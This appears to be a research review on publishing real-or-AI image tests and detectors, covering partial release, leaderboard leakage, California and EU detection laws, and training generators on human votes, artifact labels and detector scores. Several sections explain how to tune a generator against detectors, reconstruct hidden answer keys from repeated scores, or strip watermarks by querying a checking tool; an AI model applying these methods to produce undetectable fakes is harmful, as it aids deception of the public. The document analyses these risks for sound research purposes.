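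Burgess and colleagues, of Stanford University and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, make the commercial case. Distorted bodies can disturb viewers and limit what businesses can do with a generator, and developers who can't detect such flaws can't measure them or train a reward model to remove them. The performance of the researchers' own detector fell by only 9% when they trained it on 200 examples. Several public tests contain more images than that, although a company could label 200 itself in an afternoon or two.

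Leibowicz and colleagues give examples of harmless uses. An early system, pix2pix, could turn a sketch of a shoe into something like a photograph, which is useful to a designer, and could add colour to black-and-white photographs. They also mention satire, digital art and video editing. Film is another harmless use, and an error such as a six-fingered hand would spoil a shot.

The reply is that deception uses the same abilities. Leibowicz and colleagues compare pix2pix with DeepNude, software that turned photographs of clothed people into nudes without their consent. They expect that a consumer tool that could reproduce any image transformation from a single example would be very valuable to artists and scientists, but would also let anyone commit that kind of abuse.

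However, most of the harmless uses don't require an image to escape detection. A picture of a shoe is just as useful if a program can recognise it as AI-generated. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest that image tools add hidden signatures or watermarks, which would catch casual misuse but not a government with its own software. A builder could therefore make images look real to people while keeping them reliably detectable by programs. The uses in design and film justify removing visible flaws much better than they justify defeating detectors.

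### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement about publication concerns facts, and experiments or records could settle much of it.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find faults that testers miss | A count of the corrections that follow a full release, compared with those that follow a summary |
| Capable adversaries get the material anyway | Known thefts and independent rebuilds, although the successful ones may never come to light |
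| Published material makes a generator more convincing | Two copies of one generator, only one of them tuned on the material, compared by people who never saw the test |
| Detectors recover after retraining | The retrained detector's accuracy on fakes made later to evade it |

The two groups would still disagree about what to do with the answers. Suppose the third experiment showed that a published quiz raised a generator's fooling rate from 40% to 50%. A detection researcher would count that as a harm of publication, to be weighed against whatever the audits had found, while a builder could accept the same figure and call it a product improvement. The fooling rate doesn't measure whether the world is better off with that generator, which depends on who uses it, how often they deceive people, and how much one values the films and shoe designs.

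## Partial release and how evaluators practise it

Evaluators can release part of a test to everyone, share more of it with people they trust, and keep the rest to themselves. Leibowicz and colleagues recommend this kind of middle course between full secrecy and full publication for detectors, and call it "goldilocks exposure".

### Goldilocks exposure

Every use of a detector can teach adversaries something, so Leibowicz and colleagues want its owner to save the strongest version for high-stakes cases, such as a video that could alter millions of lives, and for statistics that don't identify individual fakes. A few trusted organisations would share these strong detectors. Weaker versions would run as an online service with limited queries and monitoring for unusual use. Hubs such as First Draft News, a nonprofit that worked against misinformation, would vet the journalists and researchers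 in their networks and give them access. If one of them found something potentially very harmful, it would go to a stronger detector.

An owner who runs a detector as a service can cut off users, which is impossible once they have their own copies. In the fictional case of the military team that steals a reporter's password, Google notices a spike in traffic and locks the account. By then the team has already checked whether its next campaign will get past the detector, so the lock only stops it from using the account to test later campaigns.

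The weaker tier could also undermine the stronger one. If the weak detector is a cut-down copy of the strong one, images that fool it may well fool the strong one too. An owner could reduce that risk by designing the two to detect different traces, but would then have to build and maintain two separate detectors.

Vetting also costs money, so Leibowicz and colleagues worry about poorer countries. A hub can vouch only for people it has the staff to check, and a reporter in a country without a well-funded hub may have nowhere to apply. They want hubs to share access as widely as possible but to lose their own access if they vet badly. These incentives conflict, and a cautious hub would probably turn away the applicants who are hardest to check. As a partial remedy, they propose that outside funders pay forensic services to analyse images for small newsrooms and train their staff. They leave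 open who should get access, what kind of access, and who should decide.

A real-or-AI test could use similar tiers. Everyone would get the method and the overall scores, while vetted researchers would also get the images and the crowd's answers to each one.

### What three research teams withheld

Three papers from the summer of 2026 describe partial releases, each aimed at a somewhat different risk.

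Kim and colleagues, who tested 19 AI models on 198 portraits, had to publish their results while the portrait test was still running online. For each portrait, they released every model's answer, its confidence and whether it was right. Readers could work out from this whether a portrait was real, because a wrong answer of "AI" means a real photograph. To prevent anyone from using the results as an answer key for the live test, they listed the portraits under random codes and withheld the list matching codes to image files. They also withheld the random seeds that could be used to partly recreate the list, and the models' written reasons, which describe the pictures. Other researchers can ask them for this material.

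The protection is modest. Kim and colleagues concede that anyone can recover the classes by manually matching the images to their earlier public release, though not from the test alone, and that the worked examples in their figures reveal the classes of nine coded portraits. Withholding the list makes cheating less convenient and may keep one more machine-readable key out of AI training data. It does not prevent tuning, since the earlier release already includes individual people's answers.

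*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) relies on a licence. Its dataset has 470,000 real images and 530,000 manipulated ones, with 1.53 million written explanations of why an image looks real or fake. In a study, ten evaluators called the unaltered fakes real 44.9% of the time. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult fakes and examples of detector failures could help someone make fakes that are harder to catch.

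Users must agree to use the data only for non-commercial academic purposes, and they may not share, publicly host or mirror it without written approval. These terms will deter a company that respects contracts, but a tester cannot easily see what a company has trained on, and someone who finds a leaked copy has not agreed to them. The terms also rule out harmful and deceptive uses, but a university group training a non-commercial generator to make more realistic pictures for their own sake might reasonably think it was complying.

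The licence also restricts companies that make detectors, though they may be best placed to use the data. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial detectors with three open-source ones on AI-generated documents and screenshots. With false alarms held to 5%, the commercial detectors caught 57.6% of the fakes on average, and the open-source ones less than 5%. A commercial developer could still ask for approval to use XPlainVerse.

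SynCred-Bench contains 600 fake notices, receipts, news pages and similar items, all made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2, and 450 real images. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the identity and intent of anyone who asks for the data. They plan to publish the evaluation code, aggregate statistics and model predictions, but to give the images and prompts only to researchers who sign an agreement. Unlike the XPlainVerse terms, the agreement would expressly forbid training systems to generate misleading documents.

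The prompts are more sensitive here than in a portrait test because they amount to instructions for forging a receipt or a hospital bill, but the paper still prints several in full as examples. The protocol is a plan, written in the future tense, and the abstract points readers to GitHub for code and data.

Identity is much easier to check than intent. A university address shows where an applicant works, but academics also collaborate with companies that want better generators, as Burgess and colleagues did in a partnership between Stanford and Snap. An applicant might honestly intend to study detection but later use the same data to improve a generator.

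Yang and colleagues also plan to attach a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to every image they release. AI developers who want to avoid contamination could use the hashes to find and remove exact copies from their training data. The method misses altered copies because resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash completely.

### Hidden test sets

A tester can let outsiders compete on a test without showing it to them. In Facebook's 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, teams competed for a million dollars in prizes by building detectors using videos that Facebook had filmed and altered. Facebook based the final ranking on different videos, taken from the platform's users.

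The hidden videos changed the result. The leader on Facebook's own videos came 905th on the users' videos. The entry that came first there had ranked fourth on Facebook's, where the top scores were close together. If Facebook had awarded the prizes using its own videos, it would have rewarded a detector that did little better than guessing on users' videos.

The two sets of videos were of different kinds, so the drop does not show that the teams had memorised anything. To test for memorisation alone, an organiser would need hidden videos made in the same way as the public ones.

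Hiding only the answer key gives less protection than hiding the images too. People can label the images themselves, and the best AI models can now label most portraits correctly, so a developer can make a fairly good key of its own. Hiding both prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check for wrong labels or biased image selection.

### How repeated scores leak the answers

Even a fully hidden test gives something away each time it returns a score. Suppose that a test has 1,000 hidden images, half of them real, and that an entrant submits 400 lists of random answers without looking at any pictures. Each list scores close to 50%, and the average distance from 50% is about 1.3 percentage points. The entrant reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that all 400 now agree with the key slightly more often than not, and then takes the majority answer for each image. With $k$ lists and $n$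 images, the combined list should score about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For 400 lists and 1,000 images this comes to about 69%. On new images the entrant would still be guessing.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, and it rounds what it shows. If $a_t$ is the accuracy of submission $t$ and $b_{t-1}$ is the score already on the board, the board next shows

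$$b_t=\begin{cases}[a_t]_\eta & \text{if } a_t>b_{t-1}+\eta\\ b_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $[a_t]_\eta$ is $a_t$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.

With a step of two percentage points and a best score of 80%, a submission that scores 81.3% leaves the board at 80%, and one that scores 82.6% moves it to 82%. If the first of the entrant's random lists appears as 50%, a later list must beat 52% to move the board, and about one in ten will. Once the board shows 52%, only about one in 175 will beat 54%. The board will probably move only a few times in 400 submissions, so the entrant no longer learns which half of the lists to reverse.

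Blum and Hardt proved that the gap between the board and the true accuracy of the best submission so far grows at most in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, so even an entrant who submits many times gains little. For only 1,000 images, however, this limit is much looser than two points, and the example shows how the method works but not what it guarantees.

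The Ladder also has practical weaknesses. An entrant with 400 accounts could get a rounded first score from each one. Honest entrants cannot see real improvements smaller than the step. The Ladder also would not protect a detector that judges individual images, because a forger needs only one image that passes, not an accurate score. The owner of such a detector has to limit the number of queries.

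### What each measure protects

The table sorts the main measures by the two harms described earlier: tuning a generator to fool people or detectors, and contaminating a detector's training data.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer key | Contamination; little effect on tuning | Outsiders label the images themselves, or find the key in feedback or file names |
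| Delayed release | Both, until the release date | A new generator can still exploit what an old test showed about viewers |
| Aggregate scores only | Mainly tuning | Two overlapping averages can reveal the result for one image |
| Licence | Both, among people who keep to it | Testers rarely see what others train on, and copies leak |
| Query limit | Tuning against a detector; also leaks through repeated scores | One person opens many accounts or trains a similar detector |
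| Replacement of images | Contamination | The new images differ in difficulty, and earlier tuning remains |

Correcting an aggregate score can reveal the score of a single image. Suppose a tester reports that 100 images from one generator had an average fooling rate of 40.0%, then removes one image and reports 39.8% for the other 99. The original rates add up to 4,000 percentage points and the remaining ones to about 3,940, so the removed image fooled roughly 60% of viewers, give or take about ten points for rounding. A tester can avoid the problem by publishing corrections in batches.

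Delaying release works better for a detector than for viewers' answers. The detector's owner can use the time to train a successor, but viewers may judge images in much the same way after the delay, so a developer can still use their answers to learn which images people trust.

Replacing the images is the most reliable remedy for contamination, and Narang and colleagues call for periodic updates to their own benchmark. But a detector's score can also fall on new images because they come from unfamiliar generators. One model that they trained on XPlainVerse, LLaVA-1.6-7B, had an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines how many fakes a detector catches with how many of the images it flags are fake. On images from generators left out of its training, the score fell to 25%. Contamination cannot explain that fall, because the model had not trained on the test images behind the first score either.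 A tester who introduces new images and new generators together could mistake a drop caused by the new generators for evidence that the model had memorised the old images, so some of the new images should come from the old generators.

### Free detection tools required by law

Research teams can choose how much to release, but companies that build image generators have less choice. As of December 2026, California requires them to provide a free public tool for checking images, and European Union law requires them to make their output detectable.

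California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it covered services with more than a million monthly visitors or users and required each to offer a free public "AI detection tool". The name was misleading because, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the tool had to recognise only the company's own output, not AI-generated images in general.

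An amendment, SB 1000, replaced those rules on 30 September and took effect at once. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment renamed the tool a "disclosure verification tool" and removed the million-user threshold. The duty now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, with a temporary exemption for assistive technology. The bill (text hosted by CalMatters, 2026) requires companies to let people upload a file or give a link, and to let other software use the tool. Companies may also send users to a qualifying tool run by someone else.

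The companies must, where technically feasible, embed a hidden mark in every image, video or audio file that their systems create or substantially alter. The mark identifies the company, the system and the time, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. A tool that reads these marks would do little to help make images look more real, because a mark has nothing to do with how the picture looks. But a forger could use the tool to help remove a mark, by uploading altered versions of a file until the tool stopped finding it. Perhaps for this reason, lawmakers allowed companies to impose reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, which brings the public tool closer to the rate-limited tier in goldilocks exposure.

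The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while older ones got four more months. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period ended on 2 December and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

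The promise of free detectors comes from the second layer, a code of practice that the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, companies that sign it agree to give users, researchers and others a way to detect their output, usually for free. Smaller companies may charge if running the detector costs them a lot. Signatories need not offer forensic detectors, which look for traces in images that have lost their marks, because the code treats that technology as not yet mature enough.

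These rules therefore barely cover the detectors at the centre of the dilemma. Leibowicz and colleagues doubted that governments could dictate how widely people share detectors, because attempts to restrict strong encryption software had gone badly. Neither California nor the EU has tried to restrict detectors. Both concentrate on marks that companies add on purpose. These marks are much easier to find than accidental traces, but they cannot help identify images from software that adds none.

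A free tool also helps only people who know about it and think to use it. Ball complains that most people cannot access the detectors, and that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. California's next phase addresses part of this problem. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to let users inspect this information without leaving the platform, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office.

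## Whether people's answers can train a generator

A developer could use people's answers to train a generator in two ways. It could show people the generator's images during training and update the generator on their answers right away, or it could fit a reward model to answers people gave earlier and use that model to score new images. The first method requires recruiting viewers but not a public quiz. A published quiz is more useful for the second, because the answers it has already collected can be used to train the reward model.

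### Listeners in place of a detector

An early attempt to train a generator on human judgments used sound rather than images. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) replaced a GAN's discriminator with crowdworkers, who judged how natural a synthetic voice sounded.

In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns by working backwards through the discriminator. If $V$ is the total score that the samples receive, $\hat{x}$ is a sample and $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, the computer needs

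$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial \hat{x}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial\theta}$$

The second factor is how the sample changes when the parameters change, and a computer can calculate it because the generator is a known formula. The first factor, the gradient, is how the score changes when the sample changes. A computer can calculate this too if the score comes from a discriminator, which is also a formula. A listener gives a verdict but no formula connecting the sound to the verdict, which is what researchers mean when they say that human judgment has no gradient.

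Fujii and colleagues estimated the gradient by trial. For each sample they drew a small random change $\Delta x$ and made two versions, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. A listener heard both and compared them on a five-point scale, which ran from 1 if the first was much more natural, through 0 if they were equal, to −1 if the second was much more natural. After $R$ comparisons with answers $\Delta D_r$, the estimate is

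$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\hat{x}}\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta D_r\,\Delta x_r$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the changes. (The paper has $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$, which makes no difference because it sets $\sigma$ to 1.) Suppose that the change is (1, −0.5) and the listener slightly prefers the version with it added. The answer is 0.5, and the comparison adds (0.5, −0.25) to the sum. A listener who hears no difference adds nothing.

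The experiment was very small. Fujii and colleagues took recordings of 199 women saying the Japanese vowel "a" and reduced 513 measurements of each recording's spectrum to two numbers. The generator produced only those two numbers and had about 40 adjustable parameters. Training lasted four rounds, with 100 sounds per round and five comparisons per sound, or 2,000 comparisons in all. Listeners' ratings rose during training, even for sounds that the generator made from new random inputs.

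The researchers also asked 96 listeners to rate sounds from across the two-number space. The listeners accepted a wider range of sounds than real speakers produce. If the same is true of pictures, a generator could learn to fool people without matching real photographs, and a detector might still identify its images as generated.

The method would be hard to scale up to images. Five random changes are enough to explore two dimensions, but a 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432, so five changes would explore less than 0.001% of them. Most of those changes would also look like faint grain, which viewers could hardly compare. Fujii and colleagues had a similar problem even with one vowel, because listeners could not hear very small changes and very large ones made the estimate inaccurate. Training also stalled if the first sounds were too far from natural, so the researchers kept restarting the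 generator until its first sounds fell in a range that people accepted.

Two later studies also used Japanese vowels. *HumanACGAN* (Ueda, Fujii and colleagues, 2021) also asked listeners whether they could recognise the sound as the intended vowel, but again used only two numbers per sound. *HumanDiffusion* (Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues, 2023) reports that HumanGAN often drifts to sounds that people reject or settles on the few they rate highest. For the alternative method, 150 listeners rated about 6,000 pairs of slightly altered sounds, and the researchers fitted a small network to the ratings. They then retrained HumanGAN for comparison, using the network in place of listeners, which allowed 10,000 rounds instead of four.

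That shortcut shows that recorded answers can guide a generator long after people stop giving them. However, the listeners had rated sounds that varied in every direction from each starting point, so the network could learn which changes were improvements. A quiz shows separate finished images, with no slightly altered copies to compare.

### Asking people about images during training

Developers can also use human verdicts on images without estimating a gradient for the viewer. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. If each step includes some randomness, the generator gives a probability to each step it takes, and the computer can calculate how changing the parameters would alter that probability. Training then makes the steps that led to well-judged images more likely. If $r$ is a person's verdict on the finished image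 and $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps left, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\right]$$

The verdict $r$ appears only as a multiplier, so a plain yes or no will do.

In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied a related method, D3PO, to image generators' well-known difficulty with hands. In each of five rounds, they generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "1 hand" and marked the deformed hands. They used these marks to train the model, treating unmarked images as better than marked ones, and the share of normal hands rose.

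*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needed fewer answers than D3PO. In each of nine rounds, an evaluator sorted 128 images into good and bad and picked the best one. A small network learned from these choices and scored every image by its similarity to the best. The share of normal hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2% after 1,152 judgments, whereas D3PO had needed about 5,000 to reach 33.3%. The 1,152 judgments would take a little over two hours at 7.3 seconds each, the average response time in Pavão's quiz.

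About two thirds of the hands were still abnormal, and the evaluators were not judging whether the pictures looked real. A hand can have five fingers and still look AI-generated. The training also used a single prompt, though in a separate test of reducing nudity, training on one prompt raised the share of acceptable images on 14 others from 57.5% to 87.0%, so some effects of training do extend to other prompts. Neither method depends on the question people are asked, so a developer could ask "does this look like a photograph?" instead. The developer would still need answers about the images the generator was making at the time, which a finished quiz can't provide.

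### Predicting viewers' verdicts

A reward model predicts people's answers so that they don't have to be questioned repeatedly. Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to predict real-or-fake labels, the kind of answer a quiz collects, in *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*. They gathered labels for 4,803 faces from two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN. They then measured how far each face was from the nearest image in a reference set, at each of seven layers of an existing image-recognition network, from fine texture to overall content. A simple formula, fitted to the labels, turned the seven distances into a probability that a person would say "real".

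| Training labels | Correct on ProGAN faces | Correct on StyleGAN faces |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| StyleGAN | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Agreement between two people | 65.5% | 58.9% |

The predictor did about as well as one person would at predicting another's answers, which is a modest result because people disagreed so often. About 62% of the StyleGAN labels were "real", so a program that always answered "real" would have scored about the same. The predictor's four-point lead over that program could be partly luck, because the test included only 310 StyleGAN faces.

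Agreement between people is not the upper limit, however. If a share $q$ of viewers call an image real, two viewers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, but a predictor that always gives the majority's answer is right with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If average agreement is $a$, no predictor that sees only the image can expect to score above

$$\frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{a-\frac{1}{2}}{2}}$$

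This comes to 71% for StyleGAN and 78% for ProGAN. For each generator, the predictor trained on that generator's faces achieved about half the possible gain over always giving the more common answer.

Kolchinski and colleagues blamed inconsistent labels and the small dataset for much of the shortfall. They also collected five judgments for each of 400 faces, to compare the predictor's scores with the share of people each face fooled. Ranking the faces by each measure gave a correlation of about 0.45 for ProGAN and 0.3 for StyleGAN, where 1 would mean the same order. A share based on five votes can easily be off by 20 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation below 1.

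Seven distances and a simple formula are also crude by current standards, and a modern vision model would probably do better with the same labels. Researchers have since built public datasets for this purpose. *RAISE* (2025) provides people's ratings, on a continuous scale, of how real 600 images look, along with models that predict those ratings. It measures realness separately from quality, because a photograph can be blurred or noisy without looking any less real.

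### How many votes an image needs

More votes per image would reduce the inconsistency. Suppose that one image fools 40% of viewers and another fools 50%, and that a developer wants to know which is more convincing. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the real one (80% power). The number of votes it needs for each image is

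$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5]}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx385$$

The Microsoft quiz falls short of that. According to Roca and colleagues' figures, its votes covered at least 1,050 images, so each image received at most about 273 votes on average. The table gives the equivalent figure for the other three tests described earlier, assuming each test spread its votes evenly. The last column shows the result of the same formula for pairs of images with fooling rates on either side of 50%.

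| Test | Votes per image | Smallest difference it can reliably show |
|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 39 | 30 percentage points |
| Kim and Kim | 158 | 16 points |
| Microsoft's Real or Not | 273 at most | 12 points |
| Detect Fakes, main phase | 900 | 7 points |

Detect Fakes is the only one of the four tests with enough votes to distinguish 40% from 50%, but its vote count overstates how much usable data it has. The site varied how long people could look at an image, so fewer votes are comparable with one another. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?*, some people also judged only one image, while one person judged more than 500.

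A developer needs this precision to rank two particular images, but not to train a reward model. Errors in individual votes partly cancel out over a large collection, so a developer with a fixed number of votes will often do better by spreading them over more images. Most quizzes are therefore limited more by the number and variety of their images than by the number of votes. Hiranaka and colleagues say a new reward model usually requires more than 100,000 training examples. Microsoft's quiz has plenty of votes by that standard, but they cover only about a thousand images.

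### What a fixed quiz leaves out

Quiz images quickly become outdated. The Microsoft votes date from the first eight days of August 2024 and cover images from generators such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. If a newer generator no longer makes the mistakes that helped people spot those images, training it to avoid them won't improve it.

A fixed quiz also provides no answers about new images, and a reward model's estimates become less reliable as training makes the generator's images less like those in the quiz. The generator may then raise its score without fooling anyone, a problem Ban and colleagues had with preference scores. The developer would therefore have to keep checking with new viewers, which means collecting its own answers.

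A vote also doesn't identify what gave the image away. A viewer who answers "AI" may have noticed a sixth finger or may have guessed. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so some studies ask for more detail. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people who called an image AI-generated also chose one of 14 reasons, such as texture, reflection or perspective, which adds at most 3.8 bits. In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants could select the squares of a 3 × 3 grid that had influenced them, which adds at most nine bits. People may be wrong about their own reasons, but their answers still give a developer an idea of where to look for flaws.

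Even a little extra detail in the reward seems to help in training. Hiranaka and colleagues tried their method with a reward of 1 for every good image and 0 for every bad one, and with a reward based on similarity to the best image. On a prompt for a narcissus reflected in a spring, 78% of the images were successful with the first reward and 91% with the second. Both versions used the same number of human judgments.

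### Marked faults as a training signal

A box around a malformed hand, like the outlines in X-AIGD, shows which part of a picture to fix. Researchers call such visible flaws artifacts, and two projects have used people's annotations of them to improve a generator.

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used a dataset of about 18,000 images made by Stable Diffusion models. According to *ImageDoctor* (2025), 27 annotators gave each image four scores and two heatmaps showing where the problems were. The project trained a model to predict these annotations and used its plausibility scores to tune Muse, a generator with a different design. Six annotators then compared images that the original and tuned versions of Muse had made from 100 new prompts. Without knowing which version had made each image, they found significantly fewer artifacts in those from the tuned version. Annotations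 of images from one family of generators can therefore help improve another, which weakens the objection that quiz images come from old models.

In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) studied flaws in generated images of people. Annotators drew boxes around distorted, missing or extra body parts in 37,554 images from four generators, and the researchers trained a detector on the boxes. The detector looks for these flaws and doesn't judge whether an image is real.

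The researchers then used the artifact detector to tune the generator SDXL. SDXL made a new set of images, the detector marked the worst faults, and the researchers added a phrase such as "weird hand" to the caption of each faulty image. They trained SDXL on these captioned images so that it learned to associate the phrases with the faults. When generating later images, they listed the same phrases as things to avoid.

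Fifteen people compared 200 pairs of pictures from the original and tuned versions, both using the list of things to avoid. The gain was modest, with the tuned version judged better in 55% of comparisons, the original in 38.7%, and neither in 6.3%. The participants looked for bodily faults and did not say whether they took either picture for a photograph, so the study doesn't measure any change in the fooling rate. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a version on yes-or-no labels, which would have shown how much the boxes contributed.

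Wang and colleagues' artifact detector was much weaker on better generators. Its average score for finding local faults was 70.7 out of 100 on DALL-E 2 and 39.5 on SDXL, but only 22.3 on Midjourney and 17.4 on DALL-E 3. They attribute this to fewer and subtler faults, many of them ambiguous even to the annotators. The detector could do even worse on later generators.

ArtifactLens, the detector that Burgess and colleagues published in February 2026, makes it much easier to keep a detector up to date. It uses an existing vision-language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, unchanged but with better instructions. The system checks for each type of fault separately, zooms in on the relevant part of the picture, and shows the model pairs of labelled examples that look alike except that only one has the fault. A program also rewrites the instructions and keeps the wording that works best.

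With up to 5,000 labelled images, ArtifactLens had an average F1 score of 0.817 on five benchmarks. With 400, half of them reserved for checking the instructions, it scored 0.744. Wang and colleagues' artifact detector scored 0.758 after training on more than 33,000 images. A few hundred labels for each type of artifact are therefore nearly enough to match a specialised detector. Burgess and colleagues did not use ArtifactLens to train a generator.

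People also agree more about faults than about whether a picture is real. When ten people checked 600 images for malformed hands, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, agreement on Kolchinski and colleagues' real-or-fake labels works out to roughly 0.3 for ProGAN and 0.1 for StyleGAN. The images and people differed, but the gap is large.

By this standard, the comments on Detect Fakes could be more useful to a developer than its half a million votes. A language model could sort the comments by type of fault and match them to the images, which might yield the few hundred labels that ArtifactLens needs. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) takes a related approach, pairing AI-generated images with written descriptions of their inconsistencies. It lists feedback for improving generators as one reason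 to locate unrealistic regions.

Fault labels can't capture an overall style such as a studio gloss, though, because it isn't confined to one area that a labeler could box. There is also less to label if, as Roca and colleagues suggest, most generators can already produce images without visible defects. Votes do reflect style. In the Microsoft quiz, the two diffusion-model images that fooled the most people, more than 75% of those who saw them, both came from Amazon's Titan v1, which had worked from a reference image as well as a prompt. A developer could learn from the votes alone that this technique was worth trying.

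## Whether published detectors can train a generator

A detector can score every new image a generator makes, which a finished quiz can't do. *RealGen*, a late 2025 paper from Shanghai AI Lab and several universities, trained an existing generator, FLUX.1-dev, to raise the "real" scores that two detectors gave its images. After training, its images also scored higher for realism on other programs. It is less clear whether people would find them more realistic, because the paper's main results come from programs.

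### Learning from differences between scores

The team used group-relative training, a method that became popular for language models. The generator makes several images from one prompt, and the detector gives each a score for how likely it is to be real. Training then compares each score with the rest of the group. If image $i$ scores $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

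where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The advantage replaces the person's verdict in the earlier formula for diffusion models. It can also be negative, which makes the steps that led to an image less likely.

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training reinforces the last two images, the fourth three times as strongly as the third, and discourages the first two. If the generator improves and its next four images score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean rises to 0.75, so training now discourages an image that scores 0.6, although it reinforced one with the same score in the first group.

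Only the differences between scores within a group affect training. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 give the same four advantages, even though they mean the detector classified every image as fake with high confidence. A detector can therefore train a generator without ever classifying one of its images as real, as long as it scores some of them slightly higher than others. If all the scores are equal, the group provides no training signal.

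Unlike a GAN, this method doesn't need the detector's weights, only a score for each image. Hiding the weights would not prevent this kind of training if outsiders could still get unlimited scores. A strict query limit would be a bigger obstacle, because every image made during training needs its own score.

### The comparison of rewards

*RealGen*'s reward uses two detectors. Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model (a program that takes both images and text), checks for faults that a person might notice, such as greasy skin or an unnaturally blurred background. OmniAID also detects odd patterns of noise that people can't see. A separate score for how well the image matched the prompt kept the generator from earning its reward with realistic images of the wrong thing.

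For comparison, the team trained the same generator on PickScore and on HPS v2.1, two reward models built from preference data. It tested the resulting generators on captions from 1,000 real photographs. The team showed GPT-5 a generated image beside a photograph of something similar and asked which was more realistic. GPT-5 and Effort, a detector that the team had held out of training, also scored images one at a time.

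| Reward used in training | Wins against photographs, judged by GPT-5 | GPT-5's "real" score (of 100) | Effort's "real" score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| HPS v2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.7 |

The detector reward did far better than either preference reward on all three measures. Effort's score is the most relevant to evasion, since training against two detectors also helped against this third one. But 31.7 out of 100 is still closer to "fake" than to "real", and an average doesn't show how many individual images Effort would have classified as real. The table also has no row for the photographs themselves, so a reader can't compare 31.7 with the score of a typical real image. Even OmniAID, which the generator had trained against, gave an average of only 37.9, up from 21.3.

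Some of the improvement over the base model may come from training the generator on a collection of mostly real photographs before using the detectors. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect or show how much each of the two detectors contributed. Their separate contributions matter because removing greasy skin could fool a person, but removing invisible noise patterns could not.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about the effect of publication than it first appears, because members of the team had helped create both detectors in the reward and would have had them without publication. Other developers can build a similar signal themselves. *Z-Image* (2025), the technical report for another generator, describes a reward model that scores "AI-Content Detection perception" (apparently, how AI-generated an image looks) alongside aesthetics and how well the image follows the prompt.

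### One judge, counted twice

GPT-5 took no part in the training, so the generator could not learn its quirks, and its verdicts are better evidence than those of the two training detectors. However, GPT-5 supplied two of the three measures in the table, which partly explains why they agree. It may also judge images in ways similar to Forensic-Chat. Both are vision-language models, and GPT-5's instructions for scoring single images were to concentrate on places where faults are common. A generator that learned to avoid greasy skin to satisfy one of them would probably score better with the other.

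The team also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts in more detail. With the rewritten prompts, the generated images beat photographs 50.2% of the time, which *RealGen* takes as a sign that they can pass for real. A judge that saw no difference and guessed would produce a rate of about 50%, but so would one that confidently picked the photograph in half of the pairs and the generated image in the other half, perhaps because some of the photographs looked too polished.

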